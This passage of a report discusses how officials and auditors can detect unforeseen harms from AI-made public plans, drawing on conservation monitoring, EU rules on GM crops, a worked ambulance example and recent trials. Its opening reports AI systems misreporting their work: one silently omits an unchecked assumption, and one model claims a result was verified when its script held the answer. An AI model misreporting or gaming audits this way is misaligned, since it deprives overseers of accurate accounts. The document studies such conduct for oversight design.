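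Still, an unmentioned obstacle could easily lead to an unforeseen harm. Suppose the system planning the hospital timetable cannot open the file of bus times, assumes that buses run all day, and does not say so. Its forecast will then not include patients who can't reach a seven o'clock dialysis session. The system hasn't left out a harm it predicted, but officials won't know the one fact that would have made them ask about these patients.

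Outright false statements are easier to catch than omissions. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote in an internal research draft that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, the model found that its script had been given the expected answer. A sceptical reader could have found this by opening the script, but a reader of the hospital forecast would have no particular sentence to doubt.

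OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This suggests an easy precaution, requiring the system to state in every forecast what it could not check and what it assumed instead. Researchers would need to test separately whether a similar instruction makes a system disclose harms. They could give it planning tasks in which the best-scoring plan has a harm that is obvious from the supplied documents, and count how often it lists that harm in its forecast with and without the instruction.

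### Outcomes and data from someone else

Once the timetable is final, an independent auditor could pick a few extra outcomes at random from a long list and measure those as well. These would still be prespecified endpoints, but the planner could not have tailored the plan to them because nobody had chosen them yet.

In the example where every draft has five problems, the winning draft has an average of 4.3 of the five possible unmeasured problems. An auditor who checked one of those five at random would find a problem about 87% of the time. The chance is 50% when problems are independent, so the method works best when selection has done the most harm.

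Having an auditor draw the outcomes to check from a list has practical limits. The city needs figures from before the change for every outcome that might be drawn, so that it can compare the new figures with them. The auditor can draw only outcomes that someone put on the list. Once the results are out, the planner knows which outcomes were checked and can choose next year's timetable to do well on them, so the auditor has to draw again each time.

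The data should also come from sources the planner does not control. The FDA's figures revealed the three missing heart attacks, and the university's instruments the Volkswagens' true emissions. In the timetable case, the ambulance service, pharmacies and hospitals outside the city could supply figures that the AI system's operator did not help produce. Interviews with patients would add some information missing from all these records.

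Internal records can help show what the planner knew. The July 2000 memo, obtained by subpoena, settled when the VIGOR authors learned of the heart attacks. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be the rejected drafts and any estimates the system calculated while comparing them. If those estimates include missed dialysis sessions but the forecast record does not, the auditor has good evidence of an omission. Even if the estimates don't include them, the system may have learned the pattern without writing it down. Officials should require the operator to keep these files as a condition of approval, because auditors cannot obtain them after they are deleted.

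### A duty to list unlikely harms

Officials could also require planners to list harms they consider unlikely. Planners could then no longer excuse an omission by saying the harm was too improbable to mention, and a proven omission would be a breach of the rules instead of a matter of judgement.

The obvious drawback is that the lists would be long. Under a penalty of 1/*d*, the planner benefits from listing every harm it can think of, however improbable, because 1 − *p* is always less than 1. It might submit 2,000 harms with a probability of 0.1% each. About two of them would happen, and the planner could point out that it had warned of both. An official who spent one minute on each entry would need 33 hours to read the list. Drug labels already have this problem. In 2011 the physician Jon Duke and two colleagues counted an average of about 70 side effects per American label, more than a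 doctor will go through in a ten-minute appointment.

One solution is to set the threshold for recording a harm by its severity. The city might require planners to record any risk of death above 1 in 10,000, but a longer bus journey only if at least one patient in 20 is likely to face it. Officials could read the 20 entries with the greatest expected harm, and the auditor could keep the rest for later comparison.

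The planner could also give a probability that the plan will cause some serious harm that is not on the list. Auditors can usefully score these estimates only across many plans. If a system puts the probability at 2% for each of 50 plans, about one of the plans should cause such a harm. If auditors find ten that did, the system is leaving out far more harms than its estimates imply, whether knowingly or not.

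## Dividing effort between predicted and unpredicted effects

If a planner estimates the probability that its list omits serious harms, an auditor can use that estimate to decide how much effort to put into looking for them. Money spent on open-ended surveillance is not available for checking the planner's forecasts. Ecologists have long argued about this trade-off, because governments fund both studies of particular threats to wildlife and broad counts of birds or mammals not designed to answer a specific question.

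### The case for testing stated hypotheses

Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, argue for targeted monitoring, in which ecologists decide what to monitor by first writing down competing hypotheses about how nature will respond to management. Their main example is the hunting rules for mallards in North America. In 1995 officials began with four models of the duck population, each given a weight of 0.25. The models differed on whether hunters mostly kill ducks that would have died anyway, and on how much worse mallards breed when they are crowded. Every spring, crews count ducks and ponds from the air. Officials compare the count with each model's forecast and give the models that predicted better more weight in choosing the next hunting rules.

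Suppose one year's count is twice as likely under the two models in which hunting adds to total deaths as under the other two. Multiplying each model's weight by its likelihood, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1, gives the first two models 1/3 each and the others 1/6 each. The count is therefore evidence that hunting adds to total deaths, and officials can use it the same year.

In conservation, surveillance usually means watching for a statistically significant decline in a species, then investigating the cause or starting to protect the species. Nichols and Williams object that a decline can take years to become significant, while the species moves closer to extinction. Even then, the surveillance hasn't shown which remedy would work. Broad counts also give the weakest evidence about rare species, which most need help. Nichols and Williams also suspect that some calls for more monitoring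 are a way to put off hard decisions.

They concede that surveillance revealed unexpected declines in British farmland birds. But they write that no programme of either kind "can be assured of consistently registering unanticipated events", and that conservationists already know of more problems than they can afford to solve. Targeted programmes also detect unexpected changes, as when the survey that counts mallards revealed a fall in pintail ducks in the late 1970s and 1980s.

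The pintail example supports targeted monitoring less strongly than it seems to, because crews who recorded only mallards would have missed the decline in pintails. A survey can test hypotheses about one species and still record others, often at little extra cost. Nichols and Williams do not want to abolish existing surveillance, and they accept that ecologists may need it where too little is known to form hypotheses.

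### What broad surveys have contributed

Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010) argue in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* that surveillance can be worthwhile even if it does not detect surprises reliably. Its value depends on how much more likely it is than targeted monitoring to detect them, and on how much the discovery is worth.

One example comes from Tasmania, where officials had counted mammals by spotlight along roads every year since 1975. When a contagious facial cancer spread among Tasmanian devils, researchers used these counts to link the disease to a fall in the animals' numbers. A new study would have taken time, and researchers would have struggled to find uninfected populations for comparison. In the eastern United States, property owners noticed that bats were dying of what turned out to be a new fungal disease, and existing counts of threatened bats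 showed how fast it was spreading. Bird surveys also confirmed reports that grassland birds were disappearing.

In these cases the surveys confirmed a problem that people had already noticed, much as hospital records often confirm what a doctor suspects about a drug. The surveys were mainly useful because they recorded conditions before the problem began, which nobody can do afterwards. Targeted research can also provide such a record. Scientists at Hubbard Brook, a forest research site, were studying how felling trees affects nutrients before they used the site to link sulphur dioxide emissions to acid rain.

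### A model of the monitoring budget

Wintle and colleagues turned the dispute into a calculation. A manager has a budget *B*, spends *v* on targeted monitoring and spends the remaining *B* − *v* on surveillance. The other quantities are:

- *R*, the reward if monitoring improves the management of a known problem
- *C*, the loss if an unforeseen problem arises and nobody detects it
- *f*, the probability that such a problem arises
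- *q*₁ and *q*₂, the probabilities that targeted monitoring and surveillance, respectively, achieve the reward
- *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probabilities that targeted monitoring and surveillance, respectively, detect the unforeseen problem if it arises.

*R* and *C* must be in the same unit, such as money or animals saved. The expected net benefit is

*V*(*v*) = *R*[1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)] − *fC*(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

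Here *q*₁ and *p*₁ depend on *v*, while *q*₂ and *p*₂ depend on *B* − *v*. The product (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) is the chance that both programmes fail to help with the known problem, so the first term is the reward times the chance that at least one succeeds. The second term is the expected loss from a surprise that both programmes miss.

If the whole budget goes to targeted monitoring, surveillance achieves nothing and the benefit is *Rq*₁ − *fC*(1 − *p*₁). If it all goes to surveillance, the benefit is *Rq*₂ − *fC*(1 − *p*₂). Surveillance is therefore the better choice when

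*Rq*₂ − *fC*(1 − *p*₂) > *Rq*₁ − *fC*(1 − *p*₁).

Collecting the terms gives *fC*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) > *R*(*q*₁ − *q*₂), or

*p*₂ − *p*₁ > (*R*/*fC*)(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

For example, suppose targeted monitoring is 60 percentage points more likely than surveillance to achieve the reward, and the expected loss *fC* is twice *R*. Surveillance should then get the whole budget only if it is at least 30 points more likely than targeted monitoring to detect the surprise. If it is no better at detecting surprises, it should never get the whole budget.

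A manager can also split the money between targeted and surveillance programmes. This often makes sense because each extra dollar brings a smaller gain as a programme grows, so the last few thousand dollars spent on a large targeted programme may do more good in a small surveillance programme.

### Where the benefit comes from

Wintle and colleagues illustrate the model with an imaginary threatened insect that lives in about 200 colonies. Good management would add 10 colonies (the reward, *R* = 10). There is a 1% chance of an unforeseen disaster (*f* = 0.01), which would destroy 100 colonies if nobody detected it (*C* = 100). Targeted monitoring has at most an 80% chance of achieving the reward, and reaching that maximum costs about $60,000. Surveillance has at most a 30% chance of success.

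With a budget of $100,000, spending everything on targeted monitoring yields an average of 7.0 colonies, compared with 2.05 for spending everything on surveillance. The best plan at that budget spends about 57% on targeted monitoring and the rest on surveillance. With a budget below about $70,000, the best plan spends everything on targeted monitoring.

Discovery contributes very little to this result, although the result looks like a good argument for watching for surprises. The expected loss *fC* is only 0.01 × 100 = 1 colony. A result of 2.05 implies that surveillance detects the disaster with a probability of about 0.05, since 10 × 0.3 − 1 × (1 − 0.05) = 2.05. Discovery therefore saves about 0.05 colonies on average.

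Most of the gain from splitting the budget comes from having a second chance to catch the known problem. If both programmes come close to their highest success rates under the split budget, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, which gives an expected 8.6 colonies, compared with 8.0 for targeted monitoring alone. Of the total gain of about 0.65 colonies, 0.60 would remain even if unforeseen disasters were impossible.

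Multiplying the two chances of failure assumes that the programmes fail independently, so that surveillance still has a 30% chance of success when targeted monitoring has failed. If both tend to fail for the same reason, such as a wet summer that keeps the insects out of sight, the gain will be smaller.

A much larger disaster changes the comparison. In the table, all the other numbers stay the same, and targeted monitoring is assumed to have no chance of detecting the disaster, which is close to the original example.

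| Loss from an undetected disaster (*C*) | Average saving from discovery | All targeted | All surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −6.5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | −92 | −92 |
| 20,000 | 10 | −192 | −187 |

Spending the whole budget on surveillance is better than spending it all on targeted monitoring only if the disaster would destroy more than 10,000 colonies, but only about 200 exist. Even in the last row, surveillance prevents just 5% of the expected loss, so the manager would gain more from finding a better way to detect surprises than from moving money between the two programmes.

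Surprises are more common in some fields. The FDA took safety-related action after approval on 32% of the new drugs in one study and 23% in a larger one, although not all of those harms were unforeseen. Suppose the chance of an unforeseen disaster is 20% instead of 1%, and surveillance detects half of such disasters. With *C* still at 100, the expected loss is 20 colonies and surveillance prevents 10 of those losses, which equals the entire benefit of managing the known problem. Surveillance would then deserve a large share of the budget even if catching surprises were its only benefit.

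The model also assumes that detecting a problem prevents the whole loss, which is rarely true. Ecologists detected the bat disease, but it still devastated bat populations. If managers could prevent only a quarter of the damage, surveillance would save 2.5 colonies in the last example instead of 10.

### Estimating how often surprises happen

*R* and the *q*s are much easier to estimate than *f*, *C* and the *p*s. Managers can ask experts what better information would be worth, and *q*₁ is roughly the statistical power of a study, but nobody can calculate the power to detect an effect that nobody has thought of.

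Wintle and colleagues suggest estimating *f* and *p* from history. For *f*, an agency could record how often it had to pay for urgent, unplanned work on a new threat and how much it spent. They think this would give *f* to within a factor of ten. For *p*, health officials could list the new diseases of the past 20 years, work out how long each had spread before anyone detected it, and compare this with surveillance spending at the time.

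Historical records include only the surprises that someone noticed. Suppose auditors reviewed 200 approved plans and discovered four serious unforeseen harms. Perhaps 2% of plans cause such a harm and the auditors found all of them, or perhaps 20% do and the auditors found one in ten and missed 36. These two possibilities call for very different budgets. The count alone can't distinguish them because it gives only the product of *f*, the share of plans that cause such a harm, and *p*, the share of those harms that auditors find.

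Two independent searches can help separate *f* from *p*, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds ten harms and another finds eight, with four in common, the second team found 4/10 = 40% of the harms the first team found. Its eight harms are then about 40% of the total, so the total is about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the conspicuous harms.

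The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich thinks the whole method is a mistake. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that a threat is no longer an unknown unknown if managers can reliably estimate its frequency, cost and chance of detection. He compares the method to catching a red koala by catching any koala and painting it red. He adds that without some check on the quality of the estimates, the model will give bad advice when the guesses are poor.

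His first argument would also rule out estimates that can be made. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and a drug regulator can estimate how many new drugs will need a new warning without knowing what it will be about. But his doubts about estimating *C* are well founded. Twenty small surprises are little help in estimating the harm from a very large one, and a single disaster on the scale of thalidomide could outweigh all the others in an average.

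Wintle and colleagues admit that their model may be most useful as a checklist for discussion. They looked for surveillance programmes justified by this reasoning and found none. They also recommend two cheap ways to discover more: analysing existing data, much of which goes unused, and publishing the data so that others can search them.

### Watching the things people value

An auditor who has no predicted effect to measure needs some way to decide what to record, even with a budget for surveillance. EU law on genetically modified (GM) crops has had to deal with this problem. *Directive 2001/18/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001) requires a company to assess a crop's risks and submit a monitoring plan before selling it. The plan must include general surveillance for harmful effects that the assessment did not anticipate, but it must include case-specific monitoring, which tests the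 risks named in the assessment, only "if necessary". Nichols and Williams would presumably have reversed those priorities.

Guidance notes in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 October 2002* describe general surveillance as a "look - see" approach. It relies mainly on routine observation, over a longer period and possibly a wider area than case-specific monitoring. Under the notes, companies should find out the state of the environment before planting begins, or compare areas with and without the crop. They should also choose locations and measurements largely according to the type of unanticipated effect they are looking for, which is difficult when they don't know what effect to expect.

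Later guidance offers a way to avoid this problem by starting from what people want to protect. A draft of the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the Post-Market Environmental Monitoring (PMEM) of genetically modified plants* (2011) includes choosing "protection goals" in general surveillance. Smets, Alcalde and colleagues (2014) explain in *The use of existing environmental networks for the post-market monitoring* that these goals reflect what society values, and that EU laws on habitats, birds and water indicate what they are. An auditor can then count farmland birds because people want to keep them, without first guessing how a crop might harm them. A city could likewise track deaths, emergency admissions and lost income among its patients, regardless of which effects were forecast for its hospital timetable.

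The drawback is that many things besides a GM crop can reduce the number of birds. Smets and colleagues catalogued 205 existing monitoring networks and concluded that they could serve only as secondary tools, for collecting baseline information. Most of these researchers worked for companies that sell GM crops, which would have to pay for anything more ambitious. But in 2025 the Spanish authorities, who have no such financial interest, reached a similar conclusion about their own networks. The networks had no data on where farmers grew maize, and their observations were too widely spaced.

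Spain records the location of every field of the GM maize MON 810 each year. Researchers could in principle use these records to compare wildlife counts near the fields with counts further away, but they would need enough counting sites close to the maize.

### Two decades of watching MON 810 maize

MON 810 maize produces a protein that kills corn borers, caterpillars that tunnel into maize stalks. The EU authorised it in 1998, before general surveillance became compulsory. Its maker, Monsanto, now owned by Bayer, began surveillance voluntarily in 2005. The company surveys farmers, searches the scientific literature and collects complaints.

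Bertho, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Results from ten years of post-market environmental monitoring*, pooled the farmers' questionnaires from 2006 to 2015, which covered 2,627 fields in eight countries. They found no unexpected harmful effects. Most of the researchers worked for Monsanto, but EFSA, which assesses the company's reports every year, has not identified any such effects either.

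The latest assessment, *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026), shows how much searching went into that result. In the 2024 season, 250 Spanish farmers completed the questionnaire, 38% of those approached. Their fields contained 6.1% of Spain's MON 810. The company surveyed nobody in Portugal, the only other country in the report. The complaint system received 436 complaints, mainly about matters such as seed quality and yield, and none about the maize's resistance to insects. The literature search found 455 publications, and the company considered five of them relevant.

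Farmers have now completed more than 4,100 questionnaires. If none of 4,100 independent reports recorded a particular harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 1,400 farms per season. But that applies only to harms that farmers would notice and the questionnaire would capture. Messéan and colleagues criticise the questionnaire for collecting too little about wildlife and habitats around the fields. It is therefore mostly a survey of what happens to the crop, although the law concerns harm to health and the environment. Even on pests, 86% of the farmers who reported many corn borers could not tell the two main species apart.

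One possible route to harm emerged that the original risk assessment had not covered. Teosinte, a wild relative of maize from Mexico and Central America, has become a weed in Spain, where it was first formally reported in 2014. Testbiotech, an organisation critical of GM crops, warned that teosinte might cross with GM maize and produce a more invasive weed. In *Update of environmental risk assessment conclusions and risk management recommendations of EFSA*, Devos, Aiassa and colleagues (2022) judged this unlikely to cause environmental harm, because several rare events would have to happen in succession.

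In *Assessment of the 2020 post-market environmental monitoring report*, Álvarez, Martín Camargo and colleagues (2022) asked the company to add teosinte to its questionnaire. The 2024 version still had no question about it, and the company maintains that the weed is irrelevant to the maize's environmental risks. The company responsible for the data thus disagreed that it was needed, even though collecting data on an effect should be the easy part of surveillance once someone has thought of it. Meunier (2024), in *In Spain, are some insects beginning to resist GM maize?*, complains that for almost 15 years the company has only partly met experts' requests for better monitoring. EFSA also reports that many of its recommendations remain unaddressed.

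Case-specific monitoring has produced more worrying results. Scientists had predicted that corn borers might become resistant to the maize's protein, so the company collects caterpillars and exposes their offspring to a dose that should stop more than 99% of them from developing. Among Mediterranean corn borers from Girona, in north-eastern Spain, the dose stopped 95.7% in 2022, 93.1% in 2023 and 91.8% in 2024. The first warning was unexpected damage in a field trial there in 2021. In *Assessment of the 2021 post-market environmental monitoring report*, Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues (2023) thought this damage might point to resistance, and EFSA now says that resistance may be evolving in the area. These results support Nichols and Williams, since people found more when they knew what to measure, but MON 810 may also have no unforeseen harms to find.

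After two decades without evidence of such harms, EFSA suggests reducing general surveillance of MON 810 to an improved complaint system and better literature searches. Whether the quiet years justify this depends on how likely the surveillance was to detect a harm. Suppose there was originally a 20% chance that the maize had a serious unforeseen harm. If surveillance had a 90% chance of detecting it by now, finding nothing lowers the probability to

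(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If it had only a 5% chance of detecting the harm, the probability is still about 19%.

EFSA's criticisms suggest that the questionnaire was unlikely to detect harm to wildlife, though more likely to detect anything that would damage a farmer's crop. Dropping it would lose little. But farmers have much less reason to complain about missing butterflies than about a poor harvest, so under the new arrangement the search for harm to wildlife would depend largely on what researchers chose to study.

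### Unforeseen effects of public plans

Another EU law, Directive 2001/42/EC, comes closer to the general case of an approved plan. It covers plans and programmes that public authorities prepare for matters such as land use, transport, energy and waste. If a plan is likely to have significant environmental effects, the authority must describe them in a report before adopting it. Article 10 requires member states to monitor the significant environmental effects of carrying out the plan, partly "to identify at an early stage unforeseen adverse effects" and to be able to take remedial action.

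The directive's list of subjects for the report can also guide the search for unforeseen harms. It includes wildlife, human health, soil, water, air, climate and cultural heritage. An authority that monitors each of these may detect a harm that its report did not predict, just as general surveillance can start from protection goals.

Article 10 may require less than its wording suggests. In its guidance on the directive, the European Commission interprets "unforeseen adverse effects" mainly as errors in the report's predictions, such as an effect that is stronger than expected, or as effects that arise because circumstances have changed. Under this reading, an authority could comply by measuring only the effects it had already listed. The article also allows authorities to use existing monitoring to avoid duplication, but audits of environmental predictions have found that existing records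 are often inadequate for determining how even the predicted effects turned out.

### Evaluators who do not know the goals

Even with good records, an evaluator can still concentrate on the effects that a plan's supporters describe. In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation, in which nobody tells the evaluators what a programme is meant to achieve. He argued that people who know the goals look for the intended effects and overlook side effects, which may be more important. An evaluator who does not know the goals has no reason to treat one effect as the main result and another as incidental.

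To evaluate the hospital timetable this way, the city would tell an outside evaluator when appointments changed and whom to interview, but not that the aim was shorter queues. Someone else would remove any mention of the aim from her documents, and she would not see the forecast record. She would ask patients, relatives and staff how their lives and work had changed since the new timetable began. Because people leave out whatever they think is irrelevant, she would also need a broad checklist. An auditor could then compare her findings with the forecast and investigate any harm missing from it.

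Critics object that evaluators who aren't told the official goals will substitute their own. Scriven answered that they should judge effects by the needs of the people affected, but they still have to decide which needs matter most. It is also hard to keep the goals from evaluators, since one remark from a receptionist about shorter queues could reveal the aim. Evaluators have rarely used the method, so there is little evidence of how many harms it finds that an ordinary evaluation would miss.

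The city can do both kinds of evaluation as long as the goal-free one comes first, because the evaluator can't forget the forecast record once she has read it. She can read it after she has finished her interviews.

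## An audit of an AI plan, worked through

The ambulance case in this section, including all its counts, is invented. An AI system proposes moving ambulance stations across a region of 40 districts, mostly from the countryside to the edges of towns, where most calls come from. Its forecast record covers response times, cost and survival after cardiac arrest. The record omits the plan's one serious harm, which is that in a few rural districts more babies will be born at home or on the road before their mothers can reach hospital.

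The scale of this example comes from a real region, which Pedersen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Prehospital Births in the Region of Southern Denmark*. The region has 1.2 million people and 39 ambulance stations. Its ambulances made 1,137,222 runs between January 2016 and June 2024, and 822 of these involved a birth. Across Europe, unplanned births outside hospital make up 0.10% to 0.61% of all births, and distance from a maternity ward is the most important risk factor.

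The invented region also has 1.2 million people and 12,000 births a year. In its 12 rural districts, 1% of babies are born before arrival, or 30 a year. In the other 28 districts the figure is 0.4%, or 36 a year.

### Before approval

Officials do five things before they let the plan start:

1. They turn the three predictions into endpoints, each with a range that would count as correct.
2. They save five years of figures on 200 recorded outcomes in every district, and give a copy to an outside body. The outcomes range from staff injuries to births before arrival, and nobody has a theory about which will change.
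3. They hold a lottery to choose 20 districts that will start first, 6 of them rural. The other 20, also with 6 rural ones, keep their old stations for at least a year.
4. They open a reporting channel for staff and residents in all 40 districts. It asks what has gone wrong with emergency care and doesn't mention the plan.
5. They give the region's medical director, who has no ties to the system's supplier, the power to halt the plan.

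The contract also has to give auditors access to the data. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of an algorithm at a public employment agency, recommends that agencies demand access to documentation and operational data before they deploy such a system. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), someone checking a claimed benefit afterwards has to recover the comparison, the time horizon, the groups affected, the mechanism and the audit trail. That is much easier if officials filed all of it when they approved the plan.

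### The first year

After a year, all three endpoints pass in the early districts.

| Endpoint | Before | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 9.5 minutes | 8.7 to 9.2 minutes | 9.0 minutes |
| Running cost | €30 million | 2% to 6% lower | 3.4% lower |
| Survival after cardiac arrest | 10% | 9% to 13% | 55 of 480 patients (11.5%) |

The survival forecast was easy to meet, because the result would have had about a 75% chance of falling within the range even if the plan had made no difference. The overall average response time conceals a large rise for rural calls. The average for 7,000 rural calls rose from 14 minutes to 19, while the average for 60,000 calls from towns fell from 9 minutes to 7.8.

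The reporting channel receives 640 reports, and auditors read all of them. Eleven concern childbirth. Eight of these come from the six early rural districts and one from the six late ones. In those eight reports, nobody blames the ambulance stations, and two parents blame the hospital for telling them to stay at home until the contractions were closer together. The medical director decides that eight reports are too few to justify halting the plan, but she tells the analysts about them.

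The analysts have divided the region's residents at random into a search half and a confirmation half. In the search half, they compare each of the 200 outcomes in the early districts with its average over the previous five years, looking for increases significant at the 5% level. Chance alone should produce about ten. They find 13, including births before arrival. Because of the reports, they also count the rural ones separately, and they choose that narrower count to confirm.

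With 13 findings to test, a result in the confirmation half needs a p-value of 0.05/13, or about 0.4%.

| Births before arrival in the early districts | Expected | Observed | Chance of a count this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search half, all 20 districts | 16.5 | 29 | 0.3% |
| Search half, 6 rural districts | 7.5 | 20 | 0.01% |
| Confirmation half, all 20 districts | 16.5 | 27 | 1.1% |
| Confirmation half, 6 rural districts | 7.5 | 18 | 0.08% |

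The finding on rural births passes. Allowing for chance variation in the five-year average raises the 0.08% to about 0.2%, which is still low enough. Three other findings, all about calls for breathing trouble, also pass, and the remaining nine do not.

Then the analysts look at the late districts. Calls about breathing trouble rose just as much there, because it was a bad winter for flu, but births before arrival did not. The six late rural districts had 16 in the whole year, close to the usual 15, while the six early ones had 38. By district, the early counts were 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3, and the late ones were 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The lottery could have split these 12 districts in 924 ways, and only five would have given a gap this large, so luck in the draw is a poor explanation.

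Officials decide to amend the plan, because withdrawing it would take away the faster ambulances that towns are getting. They put a night ambulance back in each of the six rural districts, go ahead in the 14 late districts that are not rural, and leave the late rural districts as they are. They also set a new endpoint of no more than 24 births before arrival in the six districts in the coming year. The count has about a 99% chance of meeting this endpoint if the night ambulances solve the problem, and about a 1% chance if they make no difference.

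### Leaving out a step

No single step catches this harm. The reports pointed to rural births, the confirmation half showed that the increase was probably not chance, and the late districts tied it to the plan. Leaving out almost any step would have changed the outcome:

- Without the reports, the analysts would have tested the count for all 20 districts. That had a p-value of 1.1%, so they would have dropped it. They might still have found the harm if they had planned from the start to scan rural districts separately.
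- Without the saved figures, they could only have compared early districts with late ones. In the confirmation half that is 18 rural births against about 8, which has a p-value of about 4% and also fails.
- Without a confirmation half, they would have had 13 suspected harms, nine of them due to chance.
- If all 40 districts had started together, the births would have looked just like the flu calls, as something that rose that year.
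- If nobody had the power to halt or change the plan, the 23 or so extra births would have recurred every year.

Testing only the three endpoints would have produced a clean verdict.

The audit can also miss a rare harm. If only one rural district were affected, it would have about six births before arrival in a year instead of 2.5, and about three in the confirmation half instead of 1.25. Even with no harm, chance would produce three or more in that half 13% of the time.

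An increase in deaths would be even harder to detect. *Unplanned Out-of-Hospital Birth* reports that perinatal mortality is two to three times higher in these births than in hospital ones, partly because many of the babies are premature. If 5 in 1,000 hospital babies die, 23 extra births before arrival a year would mean at most one extra death every four to nine years. An audit that counted only deaths would have to run for decades, so the baseline needs to include more frequent events from earlier in the chain of events leading to a death.

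### Five changes that defeat the audit

*The harm takes ten years.* Suppose the rural districts rely on volunteers who reach patients before the ambulance does, and these groups slowly dissolve after the local station closes. Almost nothing has changed after one year, and by the tenth year every district has switched, so there are none left to compare against. The approval could have required a few randomly chosen districts to keep their stations for ten years, required a yearly count of active volunteers, and set an expiry date after which the plan would need a new approval. The drawback is that the districts that wait would miss any benefits of the plan in the meantime.

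*Nobody can undo it.* If the region sells the old stations and their crews retire, officials cannot put the ambulances back. They could have leased the buildings out for two years instead of selling them, and started with two rural districts instead of six. But fewer districts give weaker evidence. Two districts would have about 13 births before arrival, compared with 5 expected without the plan. The probability of a count that high by chance is about 0.2%, which is good evidence for an endpoint named in advance but would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 200 outcomes. The first stage should therefore also last longer. Even then, any brain injury a child suffers at birth during that stage would be permanent.

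*It is spread thinly over millions of people.* If a country of five million adopted a similar plan that raised everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, there would be 50 extra deaths a year, in a country where about 50,000 people die each year. If half the country adopted the plan first, investigators would need over 600 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But within weeks they can measure a 20-second delay in reaching heart attack patients. Officials could have set a limit on such delays when they approved the plan, using existing research on how much each minute matters.

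People in the countryside may stop trusting the ambulance and drive sick relatives to hospital themselves, and no record would show this. A survey of 1,000 households, half in early districts and half in late ones, would probably detect a rise from 10% to 18% in the share that had done so. The survey would have to ask about emergencies in general, and someone would have to pay for it before the plan started.

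*The plan changes the records.* Suppose the AI system also supplies new dispatch software, which files most births before arrival under "maternity transport". The early rural districts would then appear to have ten such births instead of 38, and the audit would show an improvement. Officials could have required a count from the maternity wards, whose registers the plan does not change. They could also have had staff who did not know which software had handled each call recode a random sample of calls from all 40 districts under the old rules.

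### Real audits in 2025 and 2026

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the full forecast record of an AI-made public plan with the results and also searched for harms missing from the record. Evidence on outcomes is scarce even for medical AI. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that, of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a study in which 9% of such tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

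The closest thing to the ambulance audit is a trial in Kenya of AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during an appointment and warns of possible mistakes. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), served as a forecast of sorts. It found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

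The prespecified endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians wrote better notes and treatment plans with the tool. The trial confirmed part of the earlier promise but left open whether the tool makes patients healthier.

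Agweyu and colleagues also looked for harm. Independent reviewers examined 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and attributed none to the tool. An expert panel read 1,000 of the tool's most urgent warnings and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Unexpectedly, clinicians with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, 50% against 54%. The researchers suggest that the tool had already identified some of these people as having diabetes. That is plausible, and an auditor could check it by counting known diabetics in each group. The difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct these comparisons for multiple testing.

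The trial could provide little evidence about rare harms. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days is also too short to show whether clinicians lose skills by relying on the tool, a possibility the researchers raise.

Other studies have compared expectations with results but did not search for unforeseen harms. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several. In one trial, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their time on 246 tasks by 24%, but they took 19% longer. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is better evidence about people's forecasts than about what AI can do now. Microsoft advertised that its tool for writing doctors' notes saved five minutes per appointment, but a randomised trial in 14 specialties found no significant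 effect on time spent on notes.

A smaller study of the same tool, which compared its users with similar colleagues, found something closer to an unforeseen harm. Users spent about 46 seconds less on records per patient, but did more work on records after hours. An audit that tested only the promised time savings would have counted this as a modest success. Lobentanzer recommends that organisations write down expected benefits as numbers, subtract the cost of human checking, and archive the dated plan for later comparison.

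An older audit examined a plan made largely by an algorithm. In 2023, the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, adopted bus routes and school hours designed with the company AlphaRoute. On the first day of term, some children got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. The district's outside auditors conducted more than 200 interviews and published a 248-page report in 2024. They found that staff had relied on "gut feelings" about how many children would ride and had introduced several major changes at once. They also criticised staff for leaving the new hours and routes out of the proposal that the school board approved in 2022, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). AlphaRoute's chief executive called some of the findings untrue.

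Thousands of families in Louisville saw the failure without any statistical search, and the auditors' job was to explain it. Trying the plan at a few schools first would probably have exposed the problem while affecting fewer families.

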